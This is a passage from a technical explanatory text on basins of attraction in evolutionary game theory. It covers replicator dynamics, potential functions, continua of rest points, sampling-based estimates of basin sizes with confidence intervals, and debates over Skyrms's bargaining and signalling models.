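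These methods assume continuous time, in which basins are connected (Chiang and Alberto, *Stability Regions of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). In a model with discrete time steps, a population far from a state may overshoot it and land in another basin. *Long Run Evolution, Path Dependence and Global Properties of Dynamic Games* (Bischi and Kopel, 2003) shows that a basin may then consist of many separate pieces, sometimes infinitely many, even if the attractors are single points. This can happen when two different states lead to the same next state.

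### Why eigenvalues don't give the size of a basin

In a two-strategy game where each strategy does best among its own kind, the sizes of the basins are always proportional to the rates at which the two strategies attract. The eigenvalues give these rates. In the stag hunt, the rates are 1 for stag and 3 for hare, so the basins are 25% and 75%. One rate alone doesn't determine the size of a basin. A strategy that attracts at rate 1 has a basin of 1% if its rival attracts at rate 99, and 99% if its rival attracts at rate 1/99.

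With three strategies, comparing decay rates does not even reliably show which basin is larger. In Zeeman's game, disturbances of the all-A population die away at rates 1 and 3, against only 1/3 for the even mixture. Yet only about 36% of the triangle of possible starts leads to all-A, and the other 64% leads to the mixture. The eigenvalues that set these rates describe the dynamics only near the rest points, whereas the boundary between the basins depends on payoffs along its whole length.

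Two models can have the same attractors but different basins. Osinga and Marshall study relatives who can give up some of their own payoff to help each other, and who have a separate strategy for each of two roles. One model tracks only the share of cooperators in each role, while the other tracks the shares of all four combinations of strategies. With the payoffs in their example, full cooperation and full defection are the stable states of both models. The first model has its saddle at 43.9% cooperation in each role. In the second, if everyone either cooperates in both roles or defects in both, the population reaches full cooperation when more than 41.1% are cooperators. A population with 42% consistent cooperators and 58% consistent defectors therefore ends in full defection in the first model and full cooperation in the second.

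It is therefore better to treat stability and basin size separately. *Stability of the Darwinian Dynamics* does this for a model in which population sizes and traits change together. It uses eigenvalues to classify the equilibria, then a different numerical method to estimate the basins. The section after next covers estimates from sampled starting points.

### Potential functions

Some games have a potential function, a quantity that rises along every path until the population comes to rest. Every attractor is then a local peak, so the population cannot cycle, and we can find the attractors by finding the peaks.

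The replicator equation has such a function if the payoff table is symmetric, meaning that both players always earn the same. In that case, Hofbauer and Sigmund show, the average payoff itself rises, and its strict local peaks are exactly the stable rest points. Many games that are not symmetric can be made so, because adding a constant to every entry in a column doesn't change the replicator equation. For the stag hunt, subtracting 3 from the payoffs against stag hunters leaves 1 for a stag hunter and 0 for a hare hunter. The payoffs against hare hunters are already 0 and 3, so the table is now symmetric. The average payoff in the adjusted game is

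x² + 3(1 − x)²,

which has a peak at each end and its lowest point at x = 3/4, the boundary between the basins. The average in the original game wouldn't do. A population that starts with 74% stag hunters earns 2.97 on average, sinks to 2.44 as stag hunting declines, and then climbs back to 3.

In a game with three or more strategies, adding a constant to each column of the payoff matrix can make it symmetric, and so give the game a potential function, exactly when aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = aᵢₖ + aₖⱼ + aⱼᵢ for every three strategies i, j and k. Here aᵢⱼ is the payoff to i against j. In Zeeman's game the two sums are 10 and −4, so it has no potential function of this kind.

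### Conditions under which every mixed start has the same outcome

Several conditions guarantee a single outcome from every start that contains all the strategies, and they can save the work of drawing the map.

**An interior evolutionarily stable state.** If an evolutionarily stable mixture e contains every strategy, then under the replicator equation every start that includes all the strategies leads to e. Evolutionary stability means that e earns more against any slightly different population x than x earns against itself. Because all strategies earn the same against e, this advantage equals −z·Az, where A is the payoff matrix and z = x − e. Doubling the distance from e multiplies the advantage by four without changing its sign, so e has an advantage against every other population, not only nearby ones. The product of the shares xᵢ, each raised to the power eᵢ, grows at a rate equal to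 this advantage and is largest at e, so the population converges to e.

The even mixture in Zeeman's game attracts but is not evolutionarily stable. A group that plays only A earns 0 against itself, more than the −4/3 that the mixture earns against it. An interior attractor therefore does not rule out others. In rock-paper-scissors, however, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if the mixed state attracts nearby starts, it attracts every start that contains all three strategies.

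Strategy i is strictly dominated if some other strategy j earns more in every population. The ratio of their shares, xᵢ/xⱼ, then shrinks at a rate equal to the payoff gap. Since the gap never falls below some positive minimum, i dies out. Once i is very rare, it barely affects the other strategies' payoffs, so any strategy that is dominated among the rest dies out too. If repeating this leaves only one strategy, that strategy is called iteratively dominant, and it takes over from any start that includes every strategy.

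Suppose, for instance, that against A, B and C respectively, A earns 1, 0 and 9; B earns 2, 1 and 1; and C always earns 0. A does very well while C is common. But B always earns more than C, and once C is nearly gone B also earns more than A, so everyone ends up playing B. B must be present for this to happen, since a population of only A and C ends up all A. The result also depends on the rule by which players change strategies, and Hofbauer and Sigmund describe imitation rules under which strictly dominated strategies survive.

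If the potential function is strictly concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards in every direction, it has a single peak, and the population climbs to that peak from every mixed start.

If no rest point contains all the strategies, every path approaches the edge of the state space, so the population cannot settle at a mix of all of them. However, the strategies it loses may still depend on its starting frequencies.

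### How common are several attractors?

If the payoffs are unknown, one can calculate how often a randomly drawn game has more than one stable outcome. In a single population with two strategies, one game in four does, because each strategy must be the better reply to itself and each of these conditions has an even chance of holding.

Song and colleagues answer the question for two and three populations. They draw every payoff independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, keep the payoffs fixed while the populations evolve, and count the stable rest points in a million games of each kind.

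| Stable rest points | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74% | 1.30% |
| One | 64.65% | 57.28% |
| Two | 30.44% | 32.85% |
| Three | 3.49% | 6.74% |
| Four or more | 0.69% | 1.83% |
| At least two | 34.62% | 41.42% |

The starting frequencies can therefore determine the outcome in more than a third of these games. Games with three populations have several stable states more often than games with two, even though only 9% of them have a rest point where every population keeps both strategies, compared with 22% for two populations. Because the sample contains a million games, the sampling error in these percentages is about 0.05 percentage points.

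The percentages are benchmarks for one way of drawing payoffs, as Song and colleagues say, not frequencies in nature. Payoffs in real interactions are rarely independent. For example, the hare hunter's two payoffs in the stag hunt are equal, and the cost of cooperating usually enters several payoffs at once.

The probability of several stable states depends greatly on who meets whom, even when the payoffs come from the same normal distribution. If individuals interact only within their own population, the two populations play separate two-strategy games, and there are several stable states unless each game has just one. The probability of several is therefore 1 − (3/4)², or 43.75%. If individuals meet only members of the other population, there are two stable states in 2 of the 16 equally likely patterns of best replies, or 12.5%.

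The choice of what to randomise also affects the results. When Song and colleagues drew the coefficients of the replicator equation directly, instead of computing them from random payoffs, the share of two-population games with a rest point where both populations keep both strategies fell from 21.6% to 8.3%.

The counts also leave out attractors that are not points, so the game whose paths circle the edges of the square is listed under "none". They weight every stable state equally, whether it attracts half of all starts or one in a thousand. In practice, a game with two stable states is close to a game with one if either state has a tiny basin.

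## Recognising models with a continuum of final states

The methods for locating attractors assume that the attractors are separate from one another. Some models instead have a continuum of final states, such as a line of rest points or a family of nested closed paths, so a small change in the starting frequencies slightly alters the final state.

### Frequencies that never move

Suppose that two populations each choose between two strategies, and that only meetings within population 1 affect payoffs. Song and colleagues call this an avoidance game. Everyone in population 2 earns the same, so its mix never changes. If population 1 plays the stag hunt, the equations are

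dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), dy/dt = 0.

Population 1 ends up all hare or all stag, and population 2 keeps its starting share y, so the final states fill two opposite edges of the square of possible states. Each edge attracts all nearby states, but no single point on it does, because a state pushed along the edge stays at its new position. Song and colleagues call this transverse attraction.

The eigenvalues are −3 and 0 on the all-hare edge and −1 and 0 on the all-stag edge, where the zero corresponds to the direction along the edge. A program that counts a rest point as an attractor only if all its eigenvalues are negative finds none here, although every path converges. In simulations, the final values of y are spread exactly as widely as the starting values.

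### Strategies that behave alike

Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation behave identically when there are no defectors. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses this example with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

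| | against C | against D | against T |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (always cooperates) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D (always defects) | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| T (tit for tat) | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

Every mixture of C and T is a rest point. Where C's share is c, one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is 2.7c − 1.7, the growth rate of rare defectors. This line of rest points therefore attracts nearby states where c is below about 63% and repels them where c is higher.

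Under the replicator equation, the share z of tit-for-tat players changes at the rate zy(1.8z − 0.1), where y is the share of defectors. If z starts above 1/18 (5.6%), defectors die out. If it starts below, everyone ends up defecting. But the final mix of C and T depends on all the starting frequencies:

| Start (C, D, T) | Final share of C |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 10% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 29% |
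| 60%, 10%, 30% | 45% |
| 85%, 5%, 10% | 1% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.3% |

All five populations end up cooperating fully, so a simulation that records only the level of cooperation shows the same outcome for each. The final mix of strategies still matters because it determines whether defectors can return.

In a finite population, chance moves the mix of strategies along the line, a process called neutral drift. Suppose one of 20 tit-for-tat players switches to unconditional cooperation. Payoffs don't favour either strategy, so the number of unconditional cooperators has a 1/12 chance of reaching twelve before it falls to zero. When there are about twelve, a defector earns more than the other players. García and Traulsen find that their population of 20 spends much of its time on this line and leaves it when drift produces enough unconditional cooperators for defection to spread.

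A tiny payoff change removes the line of final states. If playing tit for tat lowers its users' payoff by 0.01 per round, unconditional cooperators slowly gain on them, and almost every starting point leads to universal defection. From equal starting shares, defectors return after about 300 units of time and tit for tat drives them out again. When they next return, over 1,000 units later, tit for tat is too rare to stop them. Between these two returns, the defectors' share in the equation falls below one in 10²⁰, so in any real population only mutation could bring them back. García and Traulsen report that in a finite population with mutation, such a payoff reduction produces repeated cycles.

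### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analyse a version with two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if accepted. With x for the share of proposers who offer high and y for the share of responders who would accept a low offer, the replicator equations are

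dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

When all proposers offer high, no responder faces a low offer, so all responders earn the same. Every value of y, the share of responders who would accept a low offer, is therefore a rest point. The eigenvalues along this line of rest points are 0 and 3y − 2, so the line attracts nearby states where y is below 2/3. At the only isolated attractor, all proposers offer low and all responders accept.

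Dividing one equation by the other shows that x/(y²(1 − y)) stays constant along each path, so we can calculate where any starting point leads. When half the proposers offer high at first, the population reaches the line if fewer than a third of responders would initially accept a low offer. A starting share of 10% rises to 14.5%, and one of 30% rises to 50%.

Gale and colleagues then add noise. Some learners confuse the game with another and choose at random, which pulls each population towards an even split. Payoffs exert no force along the line, so even very weak noise determines where the population goes. Noise among proposers produces a few low offers, which favour responders who accept them and push y up towards 2/3, where the line stops attracting. Noise among responders pulls y back towards 1/2. As the noise shrinks, rest points near the line satisfy

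(responder noise)/(proposer noise) = y(1 − y)/((2 − 3y)(2y − 1)).

This equation has no solution with y between 1/2 and 2/3 if the ratio is below 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8), so the low-offer state is then the only attractor. If responders are ten times as noisy, there are two solutions, an attractor at 53% and a saddle at 64%. Populations that reach the line below 64% therefore all drift to 53%, and those that reach it above 64% move to the low-offer state.

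A change in one payoff has a similar effect. If an accepted low offer gives the proposer 5 instead of 3, high offers pay better only when fewer than 40% of responders accept low ones. Noise pushes acceptance of low offers towards 50%, so the attractor near the line disappears at any noise level. It can return if confused responders refuse most low offers instead of accepting half of them.

Gale and colleagues also simulate the full game with 40 units to divide, where each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. Starting from equal shares of all strategies, proposers end up offering 7 if the two populations are equally noisy, 9 if responders are ten times as noisy, 2 or 3 if proposers are ten times as noisy, and 1 if proposers are a hundred times as noisy. The final offer also depends on the starting frequencies. In runs where noise falls as the stakes rise and all responders begin with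 the same minimum between 1 and 9, the final offer generally equals that minimum. Higher starting minimums mostly lead to an offer of 10.

When a population drifts along a line, a stopping rule can easily end a simulation too early. In a run with proposer noise of 0.01 and no responder noise, most proposers offered 9 when the frequencies stopped changing in the first five decimal places. The run continued until the first fifteen decimal places stopped changing, by which time most proposers offered 1.

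Critics doubt that this model explains why people in experiments reject low offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, attribute the result to biased mutations, because a responder who picks a minimum at random from 1 to 40 will usually refuse small offers. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, finds that the high-offer attractor does not survive realistic random shocks in finite populations. Both objections concern which noise is realistic, so they strengthen the case for stating the noise explicitly in any model with a line of rest points. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, argue that models of learning typically have such connected sets of rest points, and that the stability of these sets can depend critically on drift.

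### Conserved quantities and closed orbits

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The average payoff is always 0, so each strategy's frequency grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff. The three payoffs add up to 0, so the product of the three frequencies never changes.

The starting frequencies therefore determine a closed orbit around the even mixture. A population that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has a product of 1/32, and each strategy's share varies between 19% and 50%. Starting from 80%, 10% and 10%, the shares vary between 3.4% and 80%. In both cases, each share averages one third over time. Each share returns to its starting value after a full circuit, so its average growth rate over the circuit is zero. All three strategies must then earn the same payoff against the time-averaged population, which is possible only if that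 population is the even mixture.

The conserved product proves that the orbits are closed. The purely imaginary eigenvalues at the even mixture, ±0.58i, are not enough to prove this, because terms the Jacobian omits could make paths slowly spiral in or out.

A crude integrator can hide the closed orbits. Euler's method multiplies each frequency by 1 plus the step size h times its payoff. These three factors add up to 3, so their product is at most 1. Every step therefore lowers the conserved product or leaves it unchanged, and the simulated population spirals out towards the edge. Near the centre, the orbit grows at a rate of about h/6, so with h = 0.1 it doubles in size every 42 units of time, or about four circuits. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method has negligible error with the same step. Plotting the product over time shows any such drift.

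A small payoff change can replace the orbits with a single attractor. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, in rock-paper-scissors games, the central rest point attracts if the determinant of the payoff matrix is positive, and every other mixed start leads to the edge if it is negative. If a win earns 1.01, the determinant is positive, but the orbits shrink at a rate of only 1/600. Euler's method with a step larger than about 0.01 outweighs this shrinkage and wrongly makes the population spiral outwards.

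Closed orbits can also occur without such exact payoffs. Song and colleagues show that when two populations with two strategies each interact only with each other, a rest point with all strategies present is either a saddle or the centre of closed orbits. With randomly drawn payoffs, one such game in eight has closed orbits. The orbits stay closed if the payoffs change slightly, but adding interactions within each population can stop them from closing.

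If one population plays both roles, as the relatives do in Osinga and Marshall's model, there are four types of player. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the replicator equation then conserves the ratio z₁₁z₂₂/(z₁₂z₂₁), where zᵢⱼ is the share of people who use strategy i in the first role and j in the second. In cyclic games, populations with a ratio of 1 follow closed orbits. Usually, populations whose ratio is on one side of 1 spiral in to a mixture, and those whose ratio is on the other side spiral out to the edge. Two populations with the same strategy frequencies in each role can therefore have different long-run outcomes.

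### From closed orbits to attractors

*Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (Baek, Yi and Jeong, 2017) studies endlessly repeated games in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains 1. Errors break the line of rest points between tit for tat and unconditional cooperation into isolated rest points. If c is 0.8 and players err 1% of the time, the only rest point with all three strategies present has 9.2% unconditional cooperators, 9.2% defectors and 81.6% tit-for-tat players. Its eigenvalues are ±0.071i, and nearby populations follow closed orbits around it, completing one about every 88 units of time.

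Adding mutation at a rate of 1 in 10,000 makes this rest point an attractor. The formula of Baek and colleagues implies that the orbits shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 22,000 units of time, or 250 circuits, so a simulation of a few dozen circuits would still seem to show closed orbits. Universal defection is also an attractor, so mutation replaces the continuum of orbits with two attractors. If c is below about 0.09, only the mixed attractor remains.

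Baek and colleagues compared time averages from a grid of starting frequencies in steps of 10%. When c was below about 0.8, every start on the grid gave the same averages, but some starts not on the grid lead to everyone defecting. At c = 0.8, this happens when fewer than 8.2% of the population initially play tit for tat. The grid included no such starts because tit for tat always began with at least 10%.

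### Confirming that a continuum is real

A zero eigenvalue can occur without a line of rest points. Suppose strategies A and B earn the same against B, but A earns 1 less than B against A. The share x of A then follows dx/dt = −x²(1 − x). The eigenvalue at x = 0 is zero, but no mixture of A and B is at rest. The share of A falls roughly as 1/t, so it is still about 1% after 100 units of time.

Solving for the rest points distinguishes the two cases, because a line of rest points, unlike an isolated one, leaves at least one frequency free. In simulations, running each start ten times longer and with a smaller step also helps. End points on a true continuum stay where they are, while those that are still converging slowly move further. Adding a little noise or changing a payoff by 1%, as in the examples above, then shows which end points would remain in a less exact version of the model.

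## Measuring basins by sampling starting points

When no formula gives the size of a basin, one can estimate it by drawing many starting points at random, following each to its long-run outcome, and calculating the share that reaches each outcome.

With two strategies, the threshold gives the basin sizes directly, but with three, a formula is hard to obtain. For three strategies that each do best among their own kind, *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) runs the replicator equation from all 19,701 points of a regular grid with steps of 1/200 and counts the end points. An equally fine grid takes 1.3 million runs for four strategies and 63 million for five. Random starts avoid this growth because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of runs, not the number of strategies.

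### Drawing the starts

Most studies use the uniform distribution, under which every mix of strategies is equally likely. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) describes a uniform start as a set of independent exponential random numbers, one per strategy, each divided by their total. A program can draw starts the same way. Using ordinary random numbers between 0 and 1 instead gives too many starts near the even mix. In the stag hunt, it puts only 1/6 of starts above the threshold instead of 1/4.

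Simulations of individuals often sample starting mixes unevenly because they assign each individual a strategy at random. If each of 20 hunters tosses a coin to choose between stag and hare, 16 or more choose stag only 0.6% of the time. With 1,000 hunters, even a 75% share of stag hunters practically never comes up. To sample all mixes evenly, the program has to draw the share of stag hunters first and then assign strategies to match.

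Even when starting frequencies are drawn uniformly, one strategy rarely starts with a majority if there are many strategies. With eleven strategies, a given one starts above 50% in about one draw in a thousand.

### Following each start to its end

Each run needs a rule for when to stop and how to classify the end point. Hirota's rule works well for strict equilibria, in which each population uses a single strategy. Around each one, Hirota computes a region where rival strategies are so rare that the equilibrium strategy is certain to earn more than any of them. The rivals then become rarer still, so a run that enters the region never leaves it, and the program can stop there.

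Hirota tested this on random games between two populations, with 100 games for each number of strategies and 2,000 uniformly sampled starting points per game. One strict equilibrium in each game served as the target. Runs that had not entered any such region by time 1,000 counted as unresolved, unless a separate test on the payoffs proved that they would reach the target.

| Strategies per population | Reached the target | Unresolved |
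|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 30.2% |

With six strategies, the target's average share of starts in these samples could therefore be anywhere from 56.9% to 87.1%. Dropping the unresolved runs would give 82% and hide this range. Some of the unresolved runs may cycle forever, and others may just be slow to converge. With three strategies, the payoff test proved convergence for 784 starts whose runs were still unresolved at time 1,000.

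The payoff test also gives a lower bound on a basin's size without any simulation. In coordination games with two strategies, it finds the whole basin, but the best version covers only about two thirds of the basin with three strategies, a fifth with four and a twentieth with five. For larger games, the test is mainly useful for stopping runs earlier. With four to six strategies, runs passed the test after about 40% of the time they needed to enter the region around the target.

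### How precise the estimate is

If a share p of n independent runs ends in some outcome, the 95% interval for the basin's size is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

An estimate of 5% from 1,000 runs has a margin of error of 1.35 percentage points, so the basin's true size is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 182,000 runs.

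The formula is unreliable for rare outcomes. For example, if 2 runs in 1,000 reach an outcome, it gives a lower limit below zero. Wilson's interval, which most statistics packages include, gives 0.05% to 0.73%. If an outcome never appears in n runs, the upper limit is the p for which that result has a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p ≈ 3/n. Small basins are easy to miss, since 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of including no start from a basin that covers 0.1% of the starting points.

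These intervals assume independent runs from one game. Averages over random games also vary because the games differ. If basin shares had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across games, an average over 100 games would have a margin of error of about 6 points, however many starting points were sampled in each game. The small rise between five and six strategies in Hirota's results could easily be due to chance.

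### Dividing ten dimes

Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* considers two people who must divide a cake to which neither has a special claim. Each makes a demand. If the demands add up to no more than the cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) samples starting points for a version with ten dimes.

A population in which everyone demands five is stable, but so are some unequal mixtures. Suppose two thirds demand four and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get it, and those who demand six get it two times in three, so both groups average four. A newcomer who demands five also succeeds two times in three, but averages only 3.3.

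Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics in discrete generations from 100,000 random starts. The intervals below follow from their counts.

| Outcome | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 61.9–62.5% |
| Demands of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 27.2–27.7% |
| Demands of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 8.6–9.0% |
| Demands of 2 and 8 (misprinted as "2-7") | 1,483 | 1.41–1.56% |
| Demands of 1 and 9 | 38 | 0.03–0.05% |
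| Demands of 0 and 10 | 0 | below 0.003% |

The zero in the last row could mean a tiny basin or none. Algebra shows that there is none here. People who demand nothing earn nothing, so no mixture of these two demands is a rest point.

When Alexander and Skyrms divided the money into coarser or finer units, the share of starting points that led to fair division stayed between 57% and 63%. Who met whom had a much larger effect. On a grid of 10,000 players who bargained with their eight neighbours and copied the most successful one, 9,972 of 10,000 runs ended in fair division. When each player met eight random strangers instead, 6,833 did.

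In a large set of runs on the grid, fair division failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players demanded five at the start. If each player had picked one of the eleven demands at random, about 900 would have demanded five, and a start with fewer than 17 would never have occurred. The failures appeared only because the sampling also included lopsided starting mixes.

Combining games can also change how likely each outcome is. In *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (2022), players first choose whether to cooperate and bargain only if both do. Cooperation and fair division are both more likely in this combined game than in the separate games.

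### Signals that carry part of the message

In David Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of N equally likely states holds and sends one of N signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of N acts. Both earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. In *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009) put senders and receivers in separate populations and ran the replicator dynamics from random starting frequencies.

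Every run with two states ended in perfect signalling, but about 4.7% of runs with three states ended in partial pooling, where senders use the same signal for two of the states and the average payoff is 2/3. In the three-state game, each population has 27 possible strategies, so the state space has 52 dimensions, too many to cover with a grid.

Each of these runs stopped at a different point, so Huttegger and colleagues checked whether the populations had come to rest or were still moving very slowly. They calculated the eigenvalues for the twelve most relevant strategies. Partial pooling forms a square of rest points, and inside it two eigenvalues are zero and the others are negative, so nearby populations settle there. Huttegger (2007) proves this for the full game in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*. Perfect signallers can invade at the square's corners, so it is not an attractor,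 but a positive share of starting points still leads to it.

Huttegger and colleagues don't say how many runs the 4.7% is based on, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for it. The 95% margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.4 with 10,000.

They also simulated finite populations with the Moran process, using 1,000 runs for each size. The share of runs that failed to reach perfect signalling was 6.6% with 10,000 senders and 10,000 receivers, 14.4% with 1,000 of each and 58.6% with 100 of each. At the smallest size, some runs ended in other, even less efficient states.

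Perfect signalling in the two-state game also depends on the states being equally likely. According to *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, when one state is more common, some populations end up ignoring the signals altogether, and this happens more often as the difference grows.

### What does the size of a basin explain?

Skyrms wants to explain why people who play the division game in experiments nearly always split equally. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, take him to treat fair division's larger basin as evidence that it was more likely to evolve. That inference depends on how probable the different starting points are. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, suppose that all starting points are equally probable, which would make fair division the more likely outcome. Even then, they consider the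 explanation "statistical at best", because a substantial share of starting points leads to other outcomes.

Skyrms largely concedes this in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*. An outcome reached only from nearby starting points supports a "how possible" explanation, whereas one reached from every mixed starting point comes close to a "why necessarily" explanation, because we no longer need to know where the population started. Skyrms argues that every mixed starting point leads to fair division if people meet others who use the same strategy more often than chance.

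Suppose that people demand a third, a half or two thirds of the cake, and that a strategy with share x of the population meets itself with probability x + e(1 − x). Without correlation (e = 0), the stable unequal mixture is half modest (demanding a third) and half greedy (demanding two thirds). Everyone in it averages 1/3, while a newcomer who demands half averages 1/4 and dies out. When e = 1/5, the mixture is 5/8 modest and its members still average 1/3, but the newcomer averages 0.35, so fair division spreads. The mixture is unstable when e exceeds 1/6.

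D'Arms and colleagues object that only fair people gain from seeking each other out. Modest people succeed with any partner, and greedy people do best to avoid each other. If only fair people seek each other out, with e still at 1/5, the newcomer averages 0.30 and the unequal mixture is stable again. In their simulations, letting greedy people avoid each other to the same degree made the unequal mixture's basin about 67% larger. Reducing people's payoffs for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

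Skyrms suspects that stronger sorting of this kind would make the mixture unstable again, but D'Arms and colleagues found that it enlarged the basin further. The pairing formulas support D'Arms and colleagues over a wide range. If fair players seek each other and greedy players avoid each other with equal strength, a fair newcomer averages exactly 1/4 for any e below 1/2, so the mixture remains stable. Skyrms could be right only about sorting stronger than this.

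Barrett and colleagues raise a different problem, the choice of strategies. They add a strategy called Mix, which demands a third or two thirds of the cake with equal probability. Like fair division, Mix is evolutionarily stable, and they leave open which of the two is more robust. Mix also creates a line of rest points. In any blend of Mix with equal numbers of modest and greedy people, half of all demands are for a third and half for two thirds, so everyone averages a third of the cake.

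Adding a strategy can change the basin shares even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a modeller lists two equally good ways of hunting hare, with snares and with bows. Stag hunting still takes over only if more than three quarters of the population starts out hunting stag, but a uniform draw of starting frequencies meets that condition 6.25% of the time with three strategies, compared with 25% with two. Listing two ways of hunting stag instead raises the figure to 43.75%. A basin's share of starts therefore can't be interpreted without the list of strategies and the distribution of starts.

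Testing strategies in pairs doesn't avoid the difficulty. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) shows that a strategy can defeat each of two rivals from every starting frequency and yet have a small basin when all three are present. For example, let A earn 1 against itself and 0.1 against either rival. Let each rival earn 0.9 against A, 0 against itself and 10 against the other rival. A drives out either rival alone, but when both are present in equal numbers, A wins only if it starts with more than 98% of the population.

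We can still check whether a conclusion holds under other distributions of starts. Suppose the true distribution makes no start more than twice or less than half as likely as the uniform one does. The probability of fair division with ten dimes could then be anywhere from 31% to 81%, so fair division might not be the more likely outcome. The probability of partial pooling in the three-state signalling game could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.4%, so perfect signalling would still be likely. But Skyrms's book called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", which is too strong for three states under the replicator dynamics.

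### A game as a map from starts to outcomes

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, propose treating a game as a map from any prior (a probability distribution over starting points) to a probability distribution over outcomes. A starting point gives each player's probabilities of choosing each strategy, which play the same role as the frequencies in a population. The outcomes are sink equilibria, the closed classes that form when players switch strategies one at a time without lowering their own payoffs.

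If the prior covers only starts in which each player uses a single strategy, Hakim and colleagues can compute the map exactly. They build a Markov chain in which the probability of each switch is proportional to the player's gain from it. If one player in the two-player stag hunt starts by hunting stag and the other hare, the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter 1, so both end up hunting hare with probability 3/4. If all four combinations of strategies are equally likely at the start, both players end up hunting stag 37.5% of the time.

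Ties, or switches that change nothing for the player, complicate the calculation because they have a vanishingly small probability but may be the only way out of a group of states. The algorithm finds such groups, works out how much time the process spends in each of their states, and replaces each group with a single state. If the process spends two thirds of its time in one state and one third in another, and each has one exit, with the same probability of being taken while the process is there, it leaves by the first exit two times in three. Once no such groups remain, the algorithm drops the other ties and solves the linear equations for the probability of each outcome. The computing time grows slightly faster than the number of possible switches.

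For the same game, a uniform prior over mixed starts gives a different answer from the 37.5% found with a uniform prior over pure starts. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag, with all pairs of values equally likely. Under the replicator equations, the separatrix follows x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), and both players end up hunting stag from 3/4 − 3π/16 of the starts, or about 16%. This can happen even when one player starts below 75%, if the other starts far enough above it.

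For larger games with mixed starts, Hakim and colleagues sample starting points. They generated random games, varying the numbers of players and strategies between 2 and 12, and simulated a noisy version of the replicator dynamics on a laptop. In their example, they ran the simulation 40 times from each sampled start. They judged the estimate good enough when the running average came within 1% of the final average in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

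This criterion measures how much the estimate is still changing, not its error. The running average always approaches the final one as the last starts come in, even if the total number of starts is too small. With two equally likely outcomes, a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 9,600 independent starts. Running 40 different starts once each gives a better estimate of the overall distribution than running one start 40 times, because runs from the same start tend to end alike. Repeated runs are useful when the odds from each particular start matter.

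## Checking whether the answer survives a change of learning rule

A basin of attraction depends on the update rule as well as the payoffs. The same payoffs and starting frequencies can lead to one outcome under imitation and another under best response. Since we rarely know exactly how the members of a real population revise their strategies, it is worth checking whether the same starting frequencies lead to the same outcomes under a different rule.

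### Two strategies

In a symmetric two-strategy game played within one population, the replicator equation and best response always have the same basins. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, give a short proof. Let x be the share using strategy 1, and let π₁ and π₂ be the payoffs. The replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂).

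Under best response, people revise at a constant rate and always choose the strategy with the higher payoff, so dx/dt is 1 − x when π₁ is higher and −x when π₂ is higher. Under both rules, dx/dt has the same sign as π₁ − π₂, so they always move x in the same direction.

In this stag hunt, the replicator equation and best-response dynamics differ only in speed. Under the replicator equation, the share of stag hunters falls below 1% after 5.8 units of time from a start of 74%, but after 11.9 units from 74.99%, because imitators barely react when payoffs are nearly equal. Best responders react fully to any difference, so they take 4.3 units from either start, if one unit is the average time between a person's revisions.

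The proof doesn't carry over to two separate populations, one for each player. Suppose 95% of one population and 60% of the other hunt stag. Under the replicator equation, both end up hunting stag. Under best response, members of the first population switch to hare because too few of their partners hunt stag, while members of the second switch to stag. The first population falls below 75% before the second rises above it, so both end up hunting hare. Under best response, both populations end up hunting stag from 1/12 of all starts (8.3%), compared with the 16% found earlier for the replicator equation.

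### A third strategy

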